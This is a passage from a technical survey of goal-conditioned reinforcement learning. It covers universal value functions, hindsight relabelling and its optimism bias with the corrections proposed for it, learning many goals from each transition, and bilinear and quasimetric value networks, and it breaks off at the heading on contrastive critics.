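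Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, looked for the cause of such failures in a simple grid, where an agent picks up boxes and carries them to target squares. In one set-up, the agent learned to move all the boxes from one quarter of the grid to a neighbouring quarter, and was then tested on moving them to the diagonally opposite one. Q-learning with a neural network solved this almost perfectly with one box, but never with four. The agent could have moved all the boxes to a neighbouring quarter first and then on to the target, but it often carried one box ahead of the others, which created an arrangement that had never occurred in training. The fourth premise therefore failed because the states between the familiar start and goal were unfamiliar.

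In a second set-up, the test could not lead to unfamiliar states. Training always started with one of three boxes already on its target, while the test started with none in place. Q-learning did almost as well in the test as in training. Most of the other methods also had only a small gap, including some that learn from complete outcomes without bootstrapping. This was unexpected because many researchers had credited stitching to bootstrapping, which passes values between recordings that share a state. Bortkiewicz and colleagues found that using a larger value network narrowed the gap more than choosing between bootstrapping and complete outcomes did. These experiments used small grids and 500 million steps of experience, so the results may not carry over to robots.

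More recent methods do much better with short recordings. In *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) used *behaviour cloning*, in which a policy learns to copy the recorded action, given a later state from the same recording as its goal. Behaviour cloning alone never trains the policy on a start from one recording and a goal from another, so they trained a second network to generate states that the agent could reach by switching between the recorded behaviours, and used these states as half of the training goals.

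Average success rose from 31% to 79% in four mazes with a simple moving point, and from 0% to 54% in the largest maze. It rose from 29% to 56% when an ant had only camera images, though HIQL reached 69%. For the robot arm, each recording showed a single action, such as moving one cube or pressing one button, while the tests required several actions in a row. Success on these tests rose from 13% to 52%, compared with 44% for plain behaviour cloning with the original long recordings.

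Lawson and colleagues also tried a generator that learned only from complete recordings, without bootstrapping. Its imagined goals raised success in the point mazes only to 37%, so most of the gain came from goals beyond the end of a recording. The method is closely related to value functions, although the policy learns by copying. They proved that if all goals were imagined and the generator were exact, training would be equivalent to copying each action with a weight proportional to its value for the goal.

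In all these tests, the goals lie within the range of the training data. *Bilinear Flow Policy* (2026) deals with goals outside that range, as the fourth-room test did in 2015. The policy learns from demonstrations how actions change between one goal and another, and applies those relations to a new goal. In five simulated and two real robot tasks, it succeeded substantially more often than competing methods. However, it needs compact goal descriptions, and extending it to goals given as images or language remains future work. This limitation fits the third premise, because the difference between a new goal and a familiar one can be read much more directly from a few well-chosen numbers than from a picture.

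### Goals further away than in training

Nearby goals are easier to learn than distant ones, so it would help if an agent could train on nearby goals and then reach distant ones. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) calls this *horizon generalization* and proves that it is possible under certain conditions. The agent must choose its actions using an estimated distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning the direct distance between two states is never longer than the distance through a third. For such an agent, the best step towards a distant goal is also the best step towards a waypoint on the route. From a3, for example, the agent should go south whether its goal is c3 or the nearer square a1.

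The proof works by doubling. Suppose the agent acts perfectly for all goals closer than some distance c. A goal up to twice as far away has a waypoint closer than c, and the agent already takes the right step towards that waypoint. It therefore acts perfectly for all goals closer than 2c, and by the same argument for those closer than 4c, 8c and so on. The proof requires perfect behaviour for nearby goals from every starting state, so it does not cover regions the agent has never visited.

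Real agents succeed less often each time the distance to the goal doubles. Myers and colleagues measured the fraction of the success rate that remains after each doubling. In a simple navigation task, it was about 0.5 for networks that used the ordinary straight-line distance between embeddings, and about 0.8 for a network designed around a *quasimetric*, a distance that obeys the triangle inequality but may differ between the way there and the way back. If these fractions stayed constant, an agent that always reached nearby goals would reach goals eight times as far away in about 13% of attempts with a fraction of 0.5, and in about 51% with 0.8.

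They then trained simulated ants on goals at most 10 metres away and tested them at greater distances. Both the learning method and the form of the value function affected how much the success rate fell, but no method generalised perfectly. The success rate also fell less with the quasimetric network in a winding maze and with a simulated humanoid. In the box-moving grid of Bortkiewicz and colleagues, however, a quasimetric network did worse than an ordinary one. They suggest that its extra flexibility hurt its performance because every route in that grid is equally long in both directions.

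Even when the training data include distant goals, errors tend to grow with distance. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, give two reasons. Bootstrapping builds the value of a long route from the values of shorter ones, which may still be wrong. And whenever the update takes a maximum over several estimates, it tends to select one that is too high. Their method repeatedly splits each recorded route in half, down to single steps, and learns the values of the short pieces before those of the long ones. A route of 1,000 steps needs a chain of about ten updates, compared with up to 1,000 in ordinary bootstrapping. A second part of the training looks for shorter routes that combine several recordings. On the five hardest long-distance tasks in OGBench, the method's average score was 64, compared with the previous best of 55.

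Training an agent on distant goals can make it worse at reaching nearby ones. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026) tested this with a perfect planner that gave the agent one nearby goal after another. The agent never had to aim for a distant goal, so any loss of success had to come from its training. Policies trained by behaviour cloning performed much worse as the training goals got further away. Policies that also learned from values declined less.

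The nine-square grid shows why. From a2, the neighbouring goals a3 and a1 require opposite steps, but all six goals beyond the wall require the same step south, so knowing which of the six is the goal does not help the agent choose its next step. Zhou and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, a goal further along a recording never provides more information about the current action than a nearer one, and usually provides less. They also measured how strongly the policies' actions responded to small changes in the goal. This response weakened as the training goals became more distant, even for goals close to the agent, and the actions depended more on the agent's current state. In a further experiment, they trained policies on distant goals but made their responses to small changes in the state match those of a policy trained only on nearby goals. The actions then responded more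 strongly to the goal as well, and performance improved across a set of 16 environments, most of all in tasks with several objects.

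## Learning the values from experience

In most of the 2015 tests described so far, Schaul and colleagues gave the UVFA optimal values to learn from. An agent in a new environment has only the transitions it has experienced and a rule for computing the pseudo-reward of each transition for each goal. So it must build its training targets from its own estimates, which are wrong at first, and it learns only about places it has visited. Schaul and colleagues tried two ways of training a UVFA under these conditions.

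### Building a UVFA from a Horde

The first method uses a Horde, in which each demon learns the values for one goal, to fill the table that two-stage training needs:

1. The agent acts for a while and stores every transition.
2. The program repeatedly picks a random stored transition and a random training goal g, and makes one Q-learning update to the demon for g.
3. It builds a table with a row for each stored pair of state and action and a column for each training goal. Each entry is the value Q_g(s, a) according to the demon for that goal.
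4. It factorises the table and trains φ and ψ to output the resulting embeddings.

The table has no gaps, because a demon returns a value for any state and action, but the entries for rarely visited states may be inaccurate. Bootstrapping happens only in step 2, where each demon has its own parameters, so an error in the values for c3 can't spread to the values for b3. However, every training goal needs its own demon, and ψ gets only one example per goal.

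In LavaWorld, Schaul and colleagues trained demons for 12 goals, built a UVFA from them and tested it on 25 other goals. The UVFA generalised to these goals, although ψ had learned from only 12 embeddings.

In Ms. Pac-Man, each pellet was again a goal, and the demons learned from screen images. Schaul and colleagues built a UVFA from the demons for 29 pellets, then compared its predictions for five other pellets with the values a larger Horde had learned for them directly. They made the comparison only visually, using maps in which colour stands for value. The predicted maps resemble the learned ones, which suggests that the UVFA's predictions roughly reflected each position's distance from the pellet. The maps don't establish that an agent would eat the pellet, because the choice of action depends on small differences in value between neighbouring positions, which are hard to see in colour.

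### Q-learning with the goal as an input

The second method does without demons. The program picks a random stored transition and a random goal, and updates the UVFA itself:

Q(s, a, g) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a, g) + α · ( R_g(s, a, s′) + γ_g(s′) · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′, g) )

*Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* (Blier and Ollivier, 2021) describes this update as ordinary Q-learning that treats the pair (s, g) as the state, with the goal g fixed during each episode. When the values are stored in a table, the correct values are therefore the only ones that the update leaves unchanged on average.

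When the value function is a network, training can amplify its errors. Suppose the value of b2 for goal c3 should be 0.9, but the network returns 1.2. The target for the step from b1 to b2 is then 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, although the correct value is 0.81. Training on this target raises the network's output at b1. Because neighbouring squares have similar descriptions, it also tends to raise the output at b2, where the error began, and the outputs for the neighbouring goals b3 and c2. The targets for those goals are now too high as well, and the maximum over actions selects the highest estimate. An error like this can spread only between states in a Horde, but in a UVFA it can also spread from one goal to another and back.

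Schaul and colleagues found that training in this way easily became unstable. Much smaller learning rates sometimes helped, but they slowed learning down. The alternative was to limit what the network could return:

Q(s, a, g) = γ^(distance between φ(s, a) and ψ(g))

A distance is never negative, so the output always lies between 0 and 1. The correct values lie in the same range when reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. This bound keeps the estimates from growing without limit, though they can still be wrong. It also means the function can represent fewer kinds of values than a network with an unrestricted output.

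Schaul and colleagues then trained this version on varying fractions of the possible state-goal pairs. It generalised well once training had covered about a quarter of the pairs, but it never reached full policy quality. Bootstrapping errors and the restrictions of the distance formula are both likely causes, but the test can't separate their effects because both were present.

The instability persisted in the 2026 all-goals network of Matthews and colleagues, where the outputs for different goals share all the earlier layers and the values frequently diverged. The researchers also solved the problem by limiting the range of the estimates, passing each one through a sigmoid, whose output lies between 0 and 1.

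### Rare rewards and hindsight relabelling

Both methods from 2015 depend on the agent reaching its training goals now and then. Random steps are enough for this in a grid of nine squares, but they quickly become insufficient as the environment grows. Blier and Ollivier note that if an agent moves with some randomness in a space of n dimensions, the probability of ending up within a distance ε of a given goal shrinks in proportion to εⁿ. In six dimensions, halving ε makes success 64 times less likely. In their six-dimensional test environment, Q-learning with a goal input learned nothing.

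Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, illustrated the problem with a row of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent has to produce a given target pattern. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so an agent that acts at random will practically never succeed. Methods that encourage an agent to visit new states don't help much either, because there are too many states. In their experiment, Q-learning with a neural network solved the task only up to 13 bits.

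Their solution was *hindsight relabelling*. An attempt that misses its goal still shows how to reach the states that the agent did reach, so the agent stores the attempt again as if one of those had been the goal:

1. The program chooses a goal g, and the agent pursues it until the episode ends.
2. The agent stores each transition with goal g and the reward for g.
3. The program chooses one or more substitute goals that the agent reached in this episode, such as its final state.
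4. The agent stores each transition again with each substitute goal and the reward for that goal.
5. Training draws transitions from the replay buffer and makes off-policy updates as usual.

Suppose the agent in the nine-square grid starts at a3 with c3 as its goal, and runs out of time at b2. The final state b2 becomes the substitute goal:

| Step | Reward for goal c3 | Reward for goal b2 |
|---|---|---|
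| **a3 to a2** | 0 | 0 |
| **a2 to a1** | 0 | 0 |
| **a1 to b1** | 0 | 0 |
| **b1 to b2** | 0 | 1 |

With c3 as the goal, Q-learning has no reward to pass backwards. With b2 as the goal, the last step raises Q(b1, north, b2), and bootstrapping carries this value back to a1, a2 and a3. Since b2 is next to b3 and c2, a network with a goal input will tend to raise its values for those goals too. The agent is then more likely to head the right way the next time its goal is c3. The substitute goals also become harder without the experimenter having to plan it. At first they are places the agent reaches by accident, and they move further away as it improves.

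Relabelling requires an off-policy learning method, a reward that the program can compute for any goal, and a way to tell which goal a state achieves. With relabelling, the same Q-learning method solved the bit-flipping task with up to 50 bits.

The main experiments used a simulated robot arm with three tasks: pushing a box across a table, sliding a puck to a target beyond the arm's reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. The reward depended only on whether the object was close enough to its target. Because the arm's movements are continuous, the agent can't compare the values of all possible actions. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore used a separate policy network to propose actions and trained it with a learned value function, called the *critic*. Both networks received the goal as input. To keep bootstrapping stable, they computed the training targets with a slowly changing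 copy of the networks and clipped the targets to the range of possible values.

Without relabelling, the agent solved none of the three tasks. With a bonus for visiting new states, it made some progress on sliding. With relabelling, it solved all three almost perfectly, although half of the training episodes for lifting began with the box already in the gripper. Relabelling also helped when the goal was the same in every episode, but the agent learned faster when the goals varied. Rewards that increased as the object approached the target, a common way of making success less rare, failed on every task. Andrychowicz and colleagues noticed that such rewards penalize clumsy pushes, and that the arm sometimes learned not to touch the box.

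The choice of substitute goals mattered most for sliding. The best strategy was to choose four or eight random states from later in the same episode for each transition. Performance fell with more than eight because too little of the data still had its original goal. A lifting policy trained only in simulation succeeded in two of five trials on a physical robot. After retraining with small random errors in the observed positions, it succeeded in all five.

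Later results suggest that relabelling is not always essential. In *Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Schroecker and Isbell (2020) repeated the pushing task with a newer learning algorithm, which solved it without relabelling but used about twice as much data as it did with relabelling. When they made the target area 100 times smaller, the agent failed to learn a useful policy without relabelled data. By 2026, according to Matthews and colleagues, hindsight relabelling had become the "ubiquitous" method for goals that an agent either reaches or doesn't.

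### Why relabelled data are too optimistic

Suppose pressing a button takes an agent to a place G one time in ten and drops it into a pit the other nine times. If the agent presses the button 100 times while aiming for G, it reaches G about 10 times. Relabelling stores those 10 attempts under goal G and the other 90 under the goal "pit". Every relabelled attempt under G is a success, so in these data the button appears to reach G every time.

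The agent also stores all 100 attempts under their original goal, which reduces the error without removing it. If every attempt is stored once with its original goal and k times with a substitute, the data under goal G look like this:

| Relabelled copies per attempt | Successes | Attempts | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| **1** | 20 | 110 | 18% |
| **4** | 50 | 140 | 36% |
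| **8** | 90 | 180 | 50% |

Suppose there is also a safe route to G that takes eight steps and, with γ = 0.9, has a value of 0.48. The button's true value is 0.1, but with eight relabelled copies it appears to be 0.5, so the agent prefers the button. The error grows if the agent also presses the button while pursuing other goals. Suppose it does so another 900 times and lands on G in 90 of them. Four relabelled copies of each of those 90 presses add 360 successes under goal G and no failures, which raises the apparent success rate from 36% to 82%.

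Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, express the bias as a formula. In a slightly simplified form, the probability of the next state s′ in data relabelled with goal g is

P(s′ | s, a, g) = P(s′ | s, a) · P(g | s′) / P(g | s, a)

where P(g | s′) is the probability that relabelling will pick g as the substitute goal if the agent has arrived in s′, and P(g | s, a) is the same probability before the outcome of the action is known. For the button and goal G, the true probability of success is 0.1, P(G | s′) is 1 after a success, and P(G | s, a) is 0.1. The relabelled probability is therefore 0.1 × 1 / 0.1 = 1. The Bellman equation needs an average over P(s′ | s, a) alone, and relabelling breaks this requirement because the program picks the goal after seeing the outcome.

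Blier and Ollivier proved that relabelling is unbiased in deterministic environments, where each action has only one possible outcome, if the agent can get from any state to any goal. Many simulated robot tasks meet these conditions, including the original ones with the arm, which helps to explain why the method did so well on them.

Blier and Ollivier constructed a counterexample for environments with chance outcomes by adding an action that sends the agent to a random place and freezes it there for the rest of the episode. Wherever the agent lands, relabelling treats the action as a good way of getting there. They proved that relabelling overestimates the value of this action for every goal, from every state in which the agent can still move. In their experiment, the agent trained with relabelling learned to always choose this action, while Q-learning with a goal input but no relabelling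 learned to reach its goals in the same environment.

The bias also appears in less artificial conditions. Schroecker and Isbell added noise to the puck-sliding task, and the noise increased with the force of the arm's movements, so the arm could reduce the risk by moving gently. With relabelling, the agent learned quickly at first but settled on a noticeably worse policy than an agent that estimated the risk correctly.

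### Correcting the bias

Lanka and Wu's *ARCHER* (2018), an early correction for this bias, gives relabelled transitions more aggressive rewards than real ones. Schroecker and Isbell regarded this as a heuristic because the altered rewards are not guaranteed to cancel the bias.

In Schroecker and Isbell's own method, the agent learns to predict where it will end up after a given action. These predictions can be used to estimate values because, if reaching a goal is the only thing that earns a reward, the goal's value is proportional to the discounted probability of reaching it. A model trained on all 100 presses of the button would learn that 10% of them end at G, because its data include the 90 falls into the pit. Predictions over long periods vary too much to be reliable, so Schroecker and Isbell limited how far ahead the model predicted and combined it with ordinary bootstrapping. They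 used the larger of the two estimates as the target, reasoning that both tend to be too low. This agent succeeded more often than the one with relabelling on the noisy sliding task, and learned about as fast on the original tasks.

Blier and Ollivier removed the need to wait for rare rewards in another way, by working out what happens as the target area shrinks to a point. Their algorithm, δ-DQN, makes two changes for every transition. With a table, they are

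q(s, a, g_s) ← q(s, a, g_s) + α

q(s, a, g) ← q(s, a, g) + α · ( γ · max over a′ of q(s′, a′, g) − q(s, a, g) )

The first line raises the value for g_s, the goal that the agent achieves by being in s. The second passes values backwards for a random goal g. Because the program draws g without looking at the transition, failures appear as often as they should. The result q is a density rather than the value itself, but for any one goal it ranks the actions in the same order as the value does.

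δ-DQN learned in the environment with the freezing action and always did better than Q-learning without relabelling. However, it failed at pushing a box with the robot arm, a task that relabelling solves. Blier and Ollivier suggest two reasons. The network has to represent densities that are enormous close to the goal and tiny everywhere else. And although the first line gives the agent a signal in every state, the second still passes it on through randomly drawn goals, most of which have little to do with the transition.

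Schramm and colleagues kept the relabelled data and corrected their weight. They first gave the value function two goals: one that the policy pursues and another that determines the reward. Q(s, a, g_r, g_π) is the value for goal g_r of an agent that is heading for g_π. Relabelling changes only g_r, so the agent's actual intention stays on record. They then mixed the relabelled goals with goals drawn at random, and multiplied the error for each transition by

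W = P(g_r | s, a) / ( m · P(g_r | s, a) + (1 − m) · P(g_r | s′) )

where m is the share of random goals. Suppose m is one half in the button example. Half the data under goal G then contain 10% successes and the other half 100%, which makes 55% in total. The weight of a success is 0.1 / (0.05 + 0.5) = 0.18, and the weight of a failure is 0.1 / 0.05 = 2. The weighted share of successes is 0.55 × 0.18 = 0.1, and that of failures is 0.45 × 2 = 0.9, which are the correct probabilities. The random goals are indispensable, because relabelled data contain no failures under G, and a weight can't restore what is missing. In practice the agent doesn't know the probabilities in the formula and has to learn them with a second output of the value network.

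In a simulated driving task, the agent with ordinary relabelling learned to run a red light, while the corrected agent waited. When a simulated robot had to throw a ball that the wind blew off course half the time, the correction raised its success rate from 55% to 75%. On a physical wheeled robot with its shortest route blocked, it raised success from four goals in ten to six. The two methods did equally well in the deterministic robot-arm tasks, where no correction was needed. The correction requires about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update. Schramm and colleagues also had to limit the size of the weights to keep training stable, which reintroduces some of the bias.

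### Learning about many goals from each transition

Relabelling picks a few goals for each transition because a UVFA must be evaluated separately for each goal. If the agent instead updates the values for every goal from every transition, as in Kaelbling's table, the bias doesn't arise, because each fall into the pit also counts as a failure to reach G.

*Unicorn* (Mankowitz, Žídek et al., 2018) applies this to a UVFA with visual input. The agent moves around a three-dimensional room and collects objects by walking into them. Two hundred copies of the agent run in parallel, each pursuing a randomly chosen goal, and send their experience to a single learner. The learner computes the reward of every transition for every training goal and updates the values for all of them. To pass rewards back faster, it adds up the rewards of several steps before bootstrapping. For a goal g, this sum is reliable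 only while the agent acts as it would if it were pursuing g, so the sum stops at the first action that differs from the one with the highest current UVFA value for g.

The hardest test had four kinds of object, called key, lock, door and chest, which the agent had to collect in that order. If it collected an object out of order, it had to start again with a key. An agent with the same network that trained only on the chest collected 0.05 chests per episode, no better than acting at random, because it almost never saw a reward. Unicorn collected 4.75 when its goal was the chest. A quarter of its experience came from pursuing keys, which is easy to learn, and while holding a key it regularly bumped into a lock by accident. It learned the values for the lock from those accidents, then learned the values for the door and the chest in the same way. A third agent, which received a reward for each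 of the four objects, collected 1.05 chests. It had seen the same easy steps but couldn't give priority to the chest. Adding a fifth object to the chain made the problem much harder.

Mankowitz and colleagues also tested whether an agent can learn a goal that it never pursues. In a room with 16 kinds of object, the agent pursued only 12 but updated its values for all 16. It learned the other four almost as quickly, though its final performance on them was slightly lower. In a further test, the agent received no updates for those four and had to rely on descriptions of their colour and shape. It did better than chance, but its performance on them rose and then fell during training, presumably because the network specialised in the 12 objects it was trained on. Adding goals such as "any object of this colour" to the training set improved the results considerably.

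The computation Unicorn needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of goals, and Mankowitz and colleagues used at most 20. The all-goals network of Matthews and colleagues handles 512. Its weakness on easy goals probably arises because it doesn't receive the agent's current goal as input. It has to spread its capacity over all the goals, while a UVFA can use every layer for the current one.

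Matthews and colleagues therefore trained both kinds of network on the same experience and let the agent act on a weighted average of their values:

Q(s, a, g) = w · Q_all(s, a)[g] + (1 − w) · Q_UVFA(s, a, g)

Here Q_all(s, a)[g] is the all-goals network's output for goal g. At first, the UVFA's values for a difficult goal are close to zero for every action, so the all-goals network's values determine the action. That network may have learned roughly how to reach the goal from times when the agent reached it by accident. Once the agent begins to reach the goal on purpose, the UVFA learns more precise values from those successes. If w is small, these values soon outweigh the all-goals network's.

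This happened with the goal of collecting coal in Craftax, a game in which the agent gathers materials and makes tools. The all-goals network learned early to find coal, but never did it well. The UVFA then became good at it, although a UVFA trained alone never succeeded. Over all 512 goals, the combination did better than either network alone. A second version, in which the all-goals network guided a separately trained policy and its value function, did better still.

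These gains may not carry over to every task. In a large maze with a simulated ant, the all-goals network did about as well as ordinary relabelling, and adding a UVFA made no noticeable difference. Matthews and colleagues suggest that the main difficulty there is learning to walk, a skill that is the same for every goal. To get a fixed list of goals for the mazes, they replaced each target position with the nearest point on a grid, which would not work for goals with many dimensions.

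### Errors that build up with distance

None of these methods makes the values for distant goals reliable, because errors still add up over many updates and discounting shrinks the differences in value between actions. *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud, 2026) measured the effect in five simulated tasks. An agent with relabelling and a modern learning algorithm reached all the goals in a driving task where the furthest was about 40 steps away. In the other four tasks, where the furthest goals were more than 100 steps away, it often reached the nearby goals but failed to reach the furthest ones.

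Their remedy uses a planner during training only. For each goal g, the planner supplies a list of waypoints that ends with g itself. The critic takes two goals, as in the method of Schramm and colleagues, so it can estimate how soon an agent that is heading for g will pass a waypoint w. The policy network then learns to maximise the sum of these values:

V(s, w₁, g) + V(s, w₂, g) + … + V(s, g, g)

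Suppose g is 30 steps away, the waypoints are five steps apart and γ = 0.9. A wasted first step lowers the value of g alone by less than 0.005, but it lowers the sum by 0.15, about 33 times as much. Most of this drop comes from the nearest waypoints, where the critic is most accurate. The values for distant goals are no more accurate than before, but the policy depends on them less. After training, the agent receives only the final goal and needs no planner.

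Serris and colleagues compared this with a simpler use of waypoints, in which the policy learns to take the same action for a distant goal as for a waypoint halfway there. That worked in the driving task and two mazes but not for two simulated walking robots. One robot learned to leap towards the goal and then fell over, because leaping works for reaching a nearby point but not for continuing past it. Their own method avoids this because the policy must also reach later waypoints. It had the highest average success rate over the five tasks and came close to the best method in each.

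Serris and colleagues wrote the experiments' planners by hand for each environment, so the results don't show how the method would perform with poor waypoints. The sum rewards the agent for passing every waypoint, even one that lies off the shortest route. The amount of training needed also grows with the number of waypoints, so the most distant goals take the most training to learn.

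## Which mathematical form the value function should take

The training methods described so far work with almost any network that takes a state and a goal, but the network's form limits which functions it can learn. A limit that reflects a real property of the environment reduces the amount of data needed, because training doesn't have to rule out the excluded functions. But if the form excludes the correct value function, the network can't learn the right values from any amount of data.

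### The one-way door

A simple test is a one-way door that lets the agent step from square A to square B but forces it to take a nine-step detour back. In this section, the agent receives its reward of 1 for being at the goal, not for the step onto it. This multiplies every value by γ without changing which action is best, so a goal n steps away has the value γⁿ. With γ = 0.9, the value is 0.9 from A to B and 0.39 from B to A.

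A symmetric function has to return the same value in both directions. If both pairs are equally common in the training data, minimising the squared error gives the average, 0.64, which corresponds to a distance of about four steps. Suppose the agent is at B and its goal is A. The first step of the detour leads to a square eight steps from A, whose correct value is 0.43. This is less than 0.64, so the agent stays at B and pushes against the door forever.

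*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) proves that if travel times differ by direction, no symmetric distance can represent them all exactly. In *An Inductive Bias for Distances* (2020), a value function based on the straight-line distance between embeddings failed in every environment with this kind of asymmetry. The fully symmetric design from 2015, which uses one network for both states and goals, has the same limit. Using separate networks for states and goals avoids this limit, because a state can then have one embedding as a starting point and another as a goal.

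### Joined inputs

The most common form passes the state, action and goal to a single network:

Q(s, a, g) = network(s, a, g)

A large enough network of this kind can approximate any continuous function, so it can represent the door's effect on the value. But it has to learn every relation between states and goals from examples.

Joining the inputs early can be essential when the agent has to compare two pictures. In *Dual Goal Representations*, Park, Mann and Levine (2025) used recordings of a robot arm that presses buttons on a board. Each press changes the colour of a button and its neighbours, and the goal is a picture of the finished board. When the network received the current and goal pictures as one stacked image, the success rate was 22% on a 3-by-3 board and 65% on a 4-by-4 board. When separate layers processed the two pictures first, it was 0% on both boards. Stacking probably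 helps because even the first layer can compare the pictures button by button.

Park, Mann and Levine also tested whether a dot product of a state embedding and a goal embedding is good enough to choose actions. In one version, the agent learned its actions directly from the dot product. In the other, the dot product was used only to produce the goal embedding, which was then joined with the state as input to a second value function. The second version did better in five of six tasks. In a scene with several everyday objects, for example, it succeeded in 71% of attempts, compared with 50% for the first. The exception was a large ant maze, where it succeeded in 28%, compared with 58%. They suggest that the second version usually did better because describing a goal takes less detail than controlling a body. A position is enough to describe a goal in a maze, but controlling an agent with legs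 also requires knowing the angles of all its joints.

### Bilinear value networks

Hong and colleagues kept the dot product but gave the current state to both networks:

Q(s, a, g) = φ(s, a) · ψ(s, g)

The factor φ(s, a) describes what the action does in the current state, and ψ(s, g) describes where the agent should go next. In the nine-square grid, φ could be the direction of movement: (0, 1) for a step north, (0, −1) for south, (1, 0) for east, (−1, 0) for west and (0, 0) for a step into a wall. For the goal c3, ψ would be (0, −1) at a3, where the agent has to go south, and (1, 0) at a1, where it has to go east. The dot product is then highest for the correct step in both squares. These short vectors rank the actions but don't give the exact values.

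In the 2015 form, φ(s, a) · ψ(g), the goal c3 has the same vector in every square of the grid, so φ has to encode, for every square, which step is right for which goals. In a bilinear value network, φ only has to encode the effects of actions, which are the same for every goal. An agent that has tried an action in a state while pursuing one goal can combine what it learned about the action with what it knows about another goal.

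The bilinear form can represent any correct values if the embeddings are long enough. With four actions, four numbers are enough, because φ can mark the action with a 1 and three 0s while ψ lists the four Q-values for that state and goal. The form therefore passes the door test, since ψ(A, B) and ψ(B, A) can be completely different.

Hong and colleagues compared the forms in simulated robot tasks, using embeddings of 16 numbers and networks with about the same number of parameters. The bilinear network learned faster than the joined and 2015 forms in about half of eight tasks with a robot arm and in six of eight with a robot hand, and matched them in the rest. Even with embeddings of three numbers, it did better than the joined network. Replacing the dot product with a distance made almost no difference, but other ways of dividing the inputs, such as φ(s, a, g) · ψ(g), did worse. The division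 of the inputs therefore seems to matter more than how the network combines the two factors.

They also trained agents on one half of the goals and then continued training on the other half. The new goals were on the other side of the table in one version and further away in another. The bilinear network adapted faster in all six tests, including sliding a puck, where it had reached only 48% success on the original goals, compared with 81% for the joined network. When they froze φ and trained only ψ on the new goals, the agent still did better than with joined inputs, but worse than when they trained both factors. The network had therefore not completely separated the effects of actions from the direction to the goal.

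### Quasimetrics

As noted earlier, a quasimetric d may differ by direction but obeys the triangle inequality:

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g) and d(s, s) = 0

If d(s, g) is the number of steps from state s to goal g, the value is V(s, g) = γ^d(s, g). Some methods instead give a reward of −1 per step without discounting, so V(s, g) = −d(s, g).

The shortest distances always satisfy the triangle inequality, because travelling to g by way of w is one way of travelling to g. Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023) also proved, in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, that conversely every quasimetric gives the optimal values of some environment. The restriction therefore excludes only functions that can't be optimal values. A single goal provides no such structure, since any function of the state could be the right one.

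Liu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Residual Networks for Sample Efficient Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, built a quasimetric from a symmetric part and a one-directional part:

d(x, y) = ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ + max over i of max( hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(y), 0 )

The door example needs only one number for each part. Let φ(A) = 0, φ(B) = 1, h(A) = 0 and h(B) = 8. The symmetric part is then 1 in both directions. From A to B, the second part is zero because h increases, so the distance is 1. From B to A, h falls by 8, so the distance is 9. These distances give the required values of 0.9 and 0.39. Liu and colleagues proved that, with enough functions hᵢ, this form can approximate any continuous quasimetric on a bounded, closed space as closely as desired.

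Wang, Torralba and colleagues also designed a training method for quasimetric networks. It spreads the states as far apart as the recorded steps allow:

maximise the average of d(s, g) over random states s and goals g

subject to d(s, s′) ≤ 1 for every recorded step from s to s′

In the door example, the recorded step from A to B means that distance can be at most 1. The detour from B to A has nine recorded steps, so by the triangle inequality that distance can be at most 9. Maximisation then raises both distances to these limits, which are the correct values. The method never uses the network's own estimates as training targets, so it avoids the instability of bootstrapping.

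They tested it in MountainCar, where a car has to drive back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill. Gravity makes many movements much easier in one direction than in the other. All the data came from random driving. The table gives scores for reaching nine different goals, where 100 is the score of a planner with full knowledge of the environment.

| Form of the value function | Training method | Score |
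|---|---|---|
| **Quasimetric** | Spreading states apart | 85.6 |
| **Quasimetric** | Q-learning | 85.5 |
| **Symmetric distance** | Spreading states apart | 73.3 |
| **Unrestricted** | Q-learning | 22.1 |

Both Q-learning agents used hindsight relabelling, so the quasimetric form alone raised the score from 22.1 to 85.5. The symmetric distance scored 12 points lower than the quasimetric because it wrongly assumes that distance is the same in both directions. A planner that used only the recorded steps scored 75.9, so the quasimetric networks must have learned some useful connections that were missing from the data. The quasimetric form helped with learning many goals, but it brought no gain when the only goal was the top of the hill, where ordinary Q-learning scored 98.7 and the quasimetric method 97.7.

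The triangle inequality holds for the best policy, but not always for a policy that is still learning. For example, an agent may be able to get from s to w and from w to g, yet fail to reach g when it starts at s. A quasimetric can't represent the values of such an agent. This is a problem for algorithms that train a separate policy network, because their critic estimates the values of the current policy. In simulated robot-arm tasks, Wang, Torralba and colleagues found that quasimetric critics trained this way were among the least successful methods. A contrastive critic needed 4.9 times as much data as their own method to learn pushing, and 2.7 times as much to learn sliding.

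Liu and colleagues had obtained the opposite result with the same kind of algorithm. Their critic matched or beat the joined, bilinear and other quasimetric critics in all 12 robot tasks. This may be because their goal embedding also depended on the current state, which loosens the triangle inequality.

Random outcomes are also a problem. The earlier button leads to G only one time in ten, but a single lucky press records a step to G and so limits the distance to at most 1, as if the agent could choose that outcome. Enforcing the constraint strictly therefore causes the same error as hindsight relabelling. Wang, Torralba and colleagues assumed that every action has a fixed result, and *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (2026) makes the same assumption. The 2023 method nevertheless worked well with camera images, which don't show the full state and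 so make the results of actions look partly random.

Other methods use the triangle inequality without building it into the network. Jeon and Lee divide these into methods that apply it when updating values and methods that apply it when planning a route. *Transitive RL* (2025) is of the first kind. Like Jeon and Lee's own method, it builds the values of long routes from those of shorter ones. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a quasimetric network with updates that span several steps.

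### Contrastive critics

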